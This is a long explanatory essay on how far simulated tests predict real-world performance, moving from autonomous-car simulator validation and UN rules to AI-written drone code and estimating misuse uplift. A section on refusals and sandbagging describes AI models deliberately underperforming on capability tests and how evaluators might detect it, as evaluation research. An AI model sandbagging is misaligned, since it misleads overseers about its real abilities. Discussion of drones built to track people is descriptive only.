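The only finding about PeVi's failures that held in both simulators was that it did badly at car speeds of 72 kilometres per hour or more. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators, but they had no real car, so they can't tell which simulator was more accurate. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that combining two simulators predicted a lane-keeping system's failures better than either did alone. It checked the predictions against a third simulation, a detailed copy of a car and its track, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts a real car's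 failures.

### Making recorded drives go further

More recently, *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator that rebuilds traffic scenes from sensor recordings of real drives and lets the driving software drive through them again. Each rebuilt scene therefore has a real counterpart. The researchers, mostly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, used these pairs to correct a larger set of simulated results, much as an evaluator can use a few real trials to correct a robot arm's simulated scores.

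One measure was how close the car came to another vehicle at an intersection. Using 138 paired events and 781 simulated ones, the study estimated the average as precisely as 807 real events would have allowed. The maximum, with a perfect simulator, was 919 (138 + 781), so each simulated event was worth nearly as much as a real one. The correlation between the real and simulated distances was 0.995.

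That correlation is unusually high, probably largely because the simulator starts from a recording of the real scene, so the other cars are already in the right places. Simulators that generate their own scenes, as the drone-code simulators do, lack this advantage.

Luo and colleagues also tried the method on a four-legged robot, measuring how closely it followed commands to move at a certain speed. The correlation between simulation and reality was only 0.07 across 200 paired tests, and adding 400 simulated tests made practically no difference. Training a correction for the simulator on 50 of the pairs raised the correlation to 0.62. But those pairs could then no longer be used for the estimate itself, and its variance fell by only about 6%. An evaluator could not have predicted from the driving result that simulation would help so little with the robot, so the correlation has to be measured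 again for each new machine and each new score.

The method also estimates averages, but safety often depends on rare events. If the nearest car is about ten metres away on average, we still don't know how often that distance drops to zero. Luo and colleagues say that validation must also cover rare failures and known weaknesses, which their method doesn't address.

### What a manufacturer has to show about its simulator

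Regulators have turned these concerns into a procedure. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use simulated tests as evidence if they also assess the simulator's credibility. UN guidelines for validating automated driving set out nearly the same assessment. The pedestrian-crossing test on the Californian track can illustrate the assessment's steps, although Fremont and colleagues weren't seeking approval for a car.

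The manufacturer first states which tests the simulator will replace or support, under which driving conditions, and how serious the consequences would be if the simulator were wrong. A simulator used to choose which cases to test on the track can be less accurate than one whose results replace track tests.

The manufacturer then describes the simulator's assumptions and limits. For the crossing, these would include the simplified slope of the road and any differences between the simulated and real sensors. The manufacturer also has to state how accurate the simulator must be for the intended use. Setting this requirement early prevents it from looking at the results first and then choosing a standard that the simulator meets.

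The manufacturer next checks that the software solves its own equations correctly, then runs a sensitivity analysis, in which it changes the simulator's inputs and measures how much the results change. If starting the pedestrian half a second earlier or later turns a safe crossing into a collision, the manufacturer has to know that timing precisely, but it can be less careful about inputs that hardly affect the result.

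The manufacturer also compares simulated results with physical tests, first for separate parts such as sensors and the vehicle's movement, and then for the whole system. It has to choose suitable measures for the comparison. In the crossing tests, simulated and physical results agreed fairly well on safe and unsafe verdicts but often differed on distances.

It then estimates the remaining uncertainty, including errors in the inputs and the model, and adds a safety margin to cover it. On the track, the largest shortfall was 3.9 metres (5.85 − 1.94). A manufacturer that used this shortfall as its margin would have to require at least 6.4 metres in simulation to guarantee a real distance of 2.5 metres. The largest simulated distance was 5.95 metres, so all seven cases would fail, including the two that were clearly safe. Some of the shortfall may have come from the timing of the dummy's start,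 so a better way of starting it might reduce the margin considerably.

Finally, the manufacturer stores the version of the simulator that produced the results, records the data used to validate it, and makes sure that each result can be traced to the right version. The approval authority can audit these records, run its own tests, and ask for more when simulated and physical results disagree.

### The new UN rules

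The EU regulation already applies. More recently, on 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). There are two because countries belong to different vehicle agreements.

One, a global technical regulation, binds manufacturers only after countries write it into their own rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation's main demands are that manufacturers combine virtual, track and real-world tests, document an argument that the system is safe, and keep monitoring the system on the road. A GlobalAutoRegs entry from June 2026 records a proposal to make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain they use.

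The other is a draft UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July 2026, it will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months of the notice.

Regulators are also discussing whether manufacturers could replace physical tests with virtual ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that after a workshop on this, regulators had still not settled how to define levels of credibility or how to handle uncertainty and safety margins. They need both to decide whether a simulator matches reality closely enough, so even the field with the most experience has no agreed figure for how accurate a simulator must be.

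### AI-written driving code at an early design stage

The intended use matters just as much when a language model writes the code. Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, tested this at Volvo Cars with researchers from Chalmers University of Technology. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 and five open-weight models write Python code for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, and for a harder function that changes lanes to avoid a collision when braking can't prevent it.

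The researchers ran the lane-changing code in esmini, a simple traffic simulator, on seven scenarios. In three of them, a car cuts in and brakes suddenly 0.4 seconds ahead, less than the 0.75 seconds that UN rules allow a skilled driver to react. Others block the escape lane or check that the code doesn't change lanes unnecessarily. If the code failed, the model received a written report of what went wrong and one chance to fix the code.

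Over 20 attempts, GPT-4 produced 11 cruise control programs that passed every test, but only two for the evasive lane change. The open-weight models produced four passing programs for cruise control and none for the lane change. All of these models are old, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

The set-up is still a useful example. The simulator gave the code every vehicle's position and speed, and the code could change lanes by calling a single function, so it never had to detect a car in a camera image or control the steering on a wet road. The models also saw the results of the same seven scenarios that decided whether their corrected code passed, so those scenarios were not held out.

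Nouri and colleagues ran no physical tests and acknowledge that an oversimplified simulator is a threat to their conclusions. They argue that the threat is limited because Volvo already uses esmini for similar work, and because the code is meant for early design, when engineers want to find gaps or contradictions in the description of a function. That defence is reasonable for this purpose, since engineers can learn from a program that changes lanes into another car despite having perfect information, even without an accurate model of tyres or cameras. Passing the same test would be very weak evidence that the two successful programs were safe to put in a car. The 11 industry experts they interviewed stressed that people must still review and test such code.

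### Situations that are missing from the statistics

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has enough real miles to compare its cars directly with human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

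On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept operating on city streets.

Both findings can be true. The closure incidents injured nobody, so a statistic about injury crashes wouldn't include them. The cars can also have an excellent average over hundreds of millions of miles and still handle one uncommon situation badly. Because they share the same software, if one car misreads a closure, others are likely to make the same mistake.

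Waymo may have simulated construction closures and found no problem, or known about the problem and thought it had solved it, so these incidents don't show that its simulations left closures out. They do show why a count of simulated miles or scenarios isn't enough. In the pedestrian tests, the computer could vary the timing of the crossing endlessly but would never have produced a road closure, because nobody had written one into the scenario. The UN rules try to catch situations that the tests left out by requiring manufacturers to monitor their cars after approval.

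### Applying the same steps to drone-code tests

We can use the credibility steps to check what we know about the simulators behind the drone-code scores. The table covers Anthropic's three simulated tests, the Drone-Bench tasks that Andon Labs built for Project Pilot, and Josh Holder's DroneBench.

| Step | What the developers have published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Anthropic uses its scores to track progress and tell models apart | How accurate the simulator has to be for that |
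| Limits of the model | Anthropic names its simple graphics and the lack of hardware tests | A full account of the physics that the simulator simplifies |
| Sensitivity | Anthropic reports scores for different targets, winds and GPS faults; Holder varies mass and thrust by 10% | How the scores respond when one property of the drone changes at a time |
| Uncertainty | The number of trials in Anthropic's tests | An estimate of the simulator's own error, and a margin for it |
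| Comparison with physical tests | Descriptions and videos of one model's code on a real drone in Project Pilot | The number of real attempts there, and any paired results for the other two projects |
| Evidence retained | Task descriptions and scores, although Holder keeps the exact scoring functions hidden | Matched records of the same programs in simulation and in flight |

Developers may have filled some of these gaps without publishing the work. They also have good reasons to keep details of tests for harmful uses private. In car approval, manufacturers show their evidence to an authority without publishing all of it. An outside auditor could check a drone simulator in the same way.

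Of the missing checks, a sensitivity analysis would be the easiest to add because it needs no hardware. An evaluator could rerun finished programs after changing the simulated drone's mass, motor strength or camera delay. If a 5% change in mass reversed the ranking of two models, readers would know not to rely on that ranking. The physical comparison would cost more, but the pedestrian study shows that even one day on a track can reveal a lot. For drones, an evaluator could start with ordinary route-following in a closed test area.

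The comparison with cars is limited because the simulations have different intended uses. A carmaker seeks approval for one known system on a known vehicle under stated driving conditions. Someone evaluating a language model's capabilities wants to know what many unknown users could achieve with it on drones the evaluator has never seen. Validating the simulator against one drone would therefore support only part of the conclusion. Finding out how far the results apply to other drones would require testing several different ones, and even those wouldn't cover every machine a user might choose.

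A carmaker also seeks approval for a fixed version of its software, but a user can repair a failed robot program and try again, as Hu and colleagues' agent did on a real robot arm.

An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability also needs the opposite safety margin from a carmaker. A carmaker requires a better result in simulation than it needs in reality, but for the evaluator, the worse error is a simulator that is too hard. In the pedestrian tests, one of the 15 runs that followed a simulated pass was unsafe, while three of the eight that followed a simulated failure were safe. A simulator cautious enough for approving cars could therefore be the wrong one for ruling out a dangerous ability.

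## What a simulated score says about misuse

An evaluator assessing misuse wants to know what a person could achieve with a model's help, so code that is far too unreliable for a product can still be a concern. A land-survey company couldn't use a drone that fails four flights in five. But someone who can make five attempts at the same 20% success rate has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵, if the flights are independent), and may fix mistakes between flights.

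A simulated test scores a model working alone, but misuse also depends on the user's skill, equipment, money and patience. Some users could do the same work without AI, so evaluators also try to estimate uplift, which is how much AI adds to what people can already do.

### How far a pass or a fail should change an evaluator's mind

Take an invented case. Before the test, an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model's code would work on hardware. Code that works on hardware passes the simulated test 90% of the time, and code that doesn't work on hardware still passes 40% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives:

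P(works | pass) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 49%

P(works | fail) = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.03 / 0.45 ≈ 7%

Of 100 such programs, 30 work on hardware, and 27 of those pass the simulated test. Another 28 pass but don't work on hardware, so slightly more than half of the 55 passes are misleading. Of the 45 programs that fail the test, only three would have worked.

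This simulator is easier than reality, so a fail is strong evidence and a pass is weak evidence. If the simulator were instead harder than reality, working code might pass only 40% of the time and non-working code 5%. A pass would then raise the evaluator's belief that the code works from 30% to 77%, but a fail would lower it only to 21%. The hard simulator is therefore more useful for showing that a model is dangerous, and the easy one for ruling the danger out.

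Evaluators usually don't know which kind of simulator they have, because only paired tests can show how often working and non-working code passes. Two people who agree about the test can also disagree about the risk if they started with different beliefs. Someone who began at 5% would reach only 11% after a pass in the easy simulator.

Repeating the test in the easy simulator helps less than it seems to. A program that passed because the simulated camera never moves will pass again for the same reason, so the second pass adds almost no evidence. If the second pass were independent evidence, it would raise belief from 49% to 68%.

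### Refusals and deliberate under-performance

A model can also score low because it refuses the task or deliberately does it badly (sandbagging). Suppose either behavior eliminates a third of the passes the model would otherwise have earned in the easy simulator. The pass rates then fall from 90% and 40% to 60% and about 27%. A pass still raises belief to 49%, because both rates fell by the same factor, but a fail now leaves belief at 19% instead of 7%.

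Refusals are visible, so an evaluator can count them separately. If a model attempts 60% of trials and succeeds in half of those, its overall score is 30%, but its skill is closer to 50%. The overall score measures how the product behaves today, while skill matters more for what a determined user might eventually get out of it. Skill matters most for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't stop others from retraining it.

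Sandbagging is harder to detect, because a deliberate mistake can look like an ordinary one. The simulated drone tests provide some evidence against it. After reviewing transcripts, Anthropic attributes most of the weaker models' trouble to engineering mistakes. Sonnet 5, which nearly always failed the vehicle test, did very well in the payload test when the target stayed still, so it wasn't refusing all work of this kind. But a model could still have held back only on the harder settings. An evaluator could check by giving the same model harmless engineering tasks of similar difficulty, such as a crop survey in gusty wind. If it did far better on those, lack of skill probably wouldn't explain the low score. A developer can also test a version of its model that hasn't been trained to refuse.

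Safeguards can also make a company's service less helpful to people than its best model's score would suggest. In one biology case Anthropic investigated, its classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) limited a researcher to its weakest models. The company estimates that its models helped the researcher substantially less as a result.

### The argument that scores are a floor

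Anthropic describes its drone-code results as "a floor rather than a ceiling", because a motivated person would have far more help than a model alone in its sandbox. The company thinks a partner who did web research and ran real-world tests could help fix most of the mistakes that held the weaker models back.

The argument combines two claims. One is that a person's help would raise the score inside the simulator, which is very likely. The other is that the improved code would then do at least as well on a real drone, and that doesn't follow from the first. Roughly:

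real success with help = simulated score + gain from help − loss on hardware

The simulated score is a floor only if the gain is at least as large as the loss. (If the simulator is harder than reality, the loss is negative and the condition is easy to meet.)

In Hu and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, the agent made very large gains once it could practise on the robot, but a user who can only copy the finished program onto a machine gets none of them.

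Project Pilot also supports the floor argument, at least for skilled users, because Andon Labs' staff and their coding agents finished a job that Claude Fable 5 couldn't finish alone. But no team attempted the job without AI, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the result came from the people and how much from their agents. Anthropic describes the staff's result as neither the floor of unassisted human ability nor the ceiling of what people and AI can do together.

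### The argument that scores are too high

A simulated drone comes assembled, charged and calibrated, with sensors that behave as the written brief describes. Nobody has to find a loose wire or replace a propeller. The graphics are also simple. In the vehicle test, the evaluators marked the vehicle in the first camera image, so the code never had to find it.

Some of these simplifications make the simulated task harder than it would be for some real drones. Anthropic points out that some have better cameras and separate equipment for the step that caused most failures in its harder test settings.

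Simulated scores have both overestimated and underestimated how well models fly the same real drone. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) reports 100 real flights of a small commercial drone under the live control of five models. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between simulated and real success was 0.57. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 tracked moving objects well in simulation but lost them in real flight, where the video and command links delayed every step. Cosmos3-Edge-2B, a small model that the researchers had trained further, responded in only 0.6 seconds. It succeeded in 55% of its real flights, compared with 31.2% in simulation.

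Each combination had five flights, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Written code also doesn't have to wait for a model to respond, so delay should affect it less.

### Both arguments can hold for one project

A simulated score can understate how well a project's software will work and still greatly overstate the chance that the whole project succeeds. Suppose success requires both working software and a working machine, and that the two are independent. A beginner has a 10% chance of getting the machine to work, and an experienced team has a 90% chance. If a better model with a higher simulated score raises the chance of working software from 50% to 90%, the beginner's overall chance rises by four percentage points, from 5% to 9%, while the team's rises by 36, from 45% to 81%.

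Anthropic similarly expects AI to give small groups expertise they lacked and to help states that are short of engineers, but it expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. That constraint is weaker when an ordinary commercial drone is enough, as it was in Project Pilot.

### What reported cases can show

The people behind the weapons-software operations in Anthropic's threat intelligence report resembled the experienced team more than the beginner, since they already had hardware and expertise. One group used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers. When its field test apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to work out why. The simulated tests leave out this combination of human direction and hardware feedback.

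Anthropic says it has found people "successfully using models for this kind of work". That is a fair description of writing software, but the cases don't show how far these people would have got without AI. Experienced engineers might have written the same software more slowly or given up. The sample also leaves out people who succeeded without being noticed and people who tried briefly and got nowhere.

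Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models a year earlier were worse at improving drone and missile software. This comparison agrees with the trend in simulated scores and comes from someone who has seen real cases, but it is one company's judgement, without a measured rate for either year.

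Demonstrations by journalists and hobbyists can prove that something is possible, but one successful flight doesn't show how often the code works. NBC News reported on a cheap drone that used facial recognition to follow a person around indoors. According to OODA Loop's brief on the story, *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*, the drone flew mostly without human control, on programs built with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The description closely resembles Project Pilot, so it may not be independent evidence.

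A simulated score also doesn't prove uplift. Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours* describes two engineers who in 2024 set up a drone to find people, fly towards them and recognise faces, which they said took a few hours. Skilled people could therefore do something similar before the 2026 models existed, so it is more useful to ask whether unskilled people now can.

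The reporter Matt Smith comes closer to testing that in *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Smith, who admits his technical skills are rudimentary, tried to build an autonomous drone with advice from four chatbots. The physical work took months, even with hired experts, while the tracking software took a day. The chatbots were poor at diagnosing faults such as a misplaced wire. One refused to help with the tracking software but later produced part of what Smith had asked for. On its first autonomous flight, the drone followed its programmed route and returned to within a few feet of its starting point, but it mishandled altitude and hit the ground at high speed.

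Smith's experience fits the idea that software is no longer the hardest part for a beginner. But the flight that crashed followed a GPS route, so it didn't test the tracking software, and "done in a day" may only mean that the program ran on a desk. Even a crude simulator could probably have exposed the altitude error. Smith's test flight was more realistic than a simulation, but he lost a drone, while Anthropic's models crashed in simulation without losing any hardware. So access to hardware isn't always an advantage over a sandbox.

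We also can't learn much from one attempt about how often others would succeed. A single attempt would fail 80% of the time if 20% of people like Smith could complete such a project, and 99% of the time if only 1% could. Failure is likely in both cases, so seeing one failure hardly helps us tell which rate is right. Since nobody with similar skills tried the same project without chatbots, we can't tell whether the chatbots sped Smith up or slowed Smith down.

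### Measuring uplift

A controlled study would supply the missing comparison. Researchers could recruit people with similar skills, give them a harmless task such as getting a small drone to survey a field, and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. Both groups should have everything else they would normally use, including web search and free software.

If 12 of 20 people succeed with AI and 4 of 20 succeed without it, the uplift is 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 68. If 11 of 20 had succeeded without AI, the uplift would be only five points, even though the result with AI was the same. A simulated score can at best stand in for the result with AI, and it contains no information about how people would do without AI.

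Success rates may also miss part of the uplift. Anthropic considers speed, scale and depth when it assesses how AI changes hacking operations. For experienced drone engineers, most of the uplift may be speed. Holder suspects in *DroneBench* that, outside areas such as vision-based guidance, drones will mostly keep using simple, familiar control techniques, with AI writing the code. AI saves time for an engineer who already knows those techniques but doesn't give them a new ability. Anthropic acknowledges that its drone-code tests don't measure uplift directly.

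Research on hacking shows that uplift can change quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the harder practice hacking challenges were very difficult for both novices and technical users, even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. RAND says that people without any expertise can now solve all of them using coding agents. A study of chatbots would have been a poor guide to what the same people could do with agents. The result doesn't transfer directly to robots, because hacking challenges don't involve wiring or propellers, but uplift on the software part of a robot project might change just as fast.

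RAND adds that AI may also be helping defenders, which tests of attackers alone leave out. Likewise, an estimate of harm from misused drones would have to include any improvement in detecting or stopping them, and a flight simulator with no defender in it can't measure that.

### False alarms, false reassurance and the decisions that follow

If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model is dangerous, its developer may block people who want drone code for search and rescue, farming or a hobby. If the evaluator wrongly concludes that it is safe, people may get hurt. A simple rule weighs the two. Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, C the cost of a precaution, and H the harm it would prevent if the ability is real. The precaution is worth taking when p × H > C, or:

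p > C / H

The table applies this rule to the earlier beliefs, with invented costs.

| Precaution | Cost as a share of harm prevented | Easy simulator, pass (49%) | Easy simulator, fail (7%) | Hard simulator, pass (77%) | Hard simulator, fail (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking some requests | 10% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Withholding the model | 50% | No | No | Yes | No |

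Monitoring takes few enough resources here to be worthwhile whatever the result. It may also show investigators what people are trying to do, which a simulator can't. Rising simulated scores are enough to justify closer monitoring.

Blocking requests needs somewhat stronger evidence because it affects many innocent users. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask for drone code intends harm, and a classifier flags 95% of the people who intend harm and 1% of everyone else. Among a million people, it would flag 95 who intend harm and about 10,000 who don't. Human review of the flags might be reasonable at that rate, but automatic bans would not. Anthropic introduced its weapons classifiers after it identified real misuse, so the decision didn't rest on simulated scores alone. The company expects the classifiers to be imperfect because the same engineering has legitimate uses.

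A developer that wants to remove safeguards, or never add them, needs good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The most useful evidence would be that the model failed in a simulator known to be easier than reality, even though it was trying and had good tools and a competent human partner. Failure in a hard simulator by a model working alone is much weaker evidence. In biology, Anthropic already places the burden of proof on showing that the ability is absent. Its evaluations clearly showed that some 2025 models couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it gave them lighter safeguards. For newer models the evidence is no longer clear, and the company strengthened the safeguards without waiting for proof of danger.

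A simulated pass is rarely enough to justify withholding a model altogether, because doing so has large downsides. Tests on hardware and a controlled uplift study would be a much better basis for that decision, partly because the study could show low uplift, which reduces H. If people could cause half of the harm without the model, every threshold in the table doubles, and withholding the model is no longer justified at any level of belief.

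A company that hosts its own model can add safeguards after a mistake, but if it publishes the weights, it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If that makes the preventable harm five times as large, the threshold for withholding the weights falls from 50% to 10%. A failed test in the hard simulator would then no longer be enough to justify publishing them, because it leaves a 21% chance that the ability is real.
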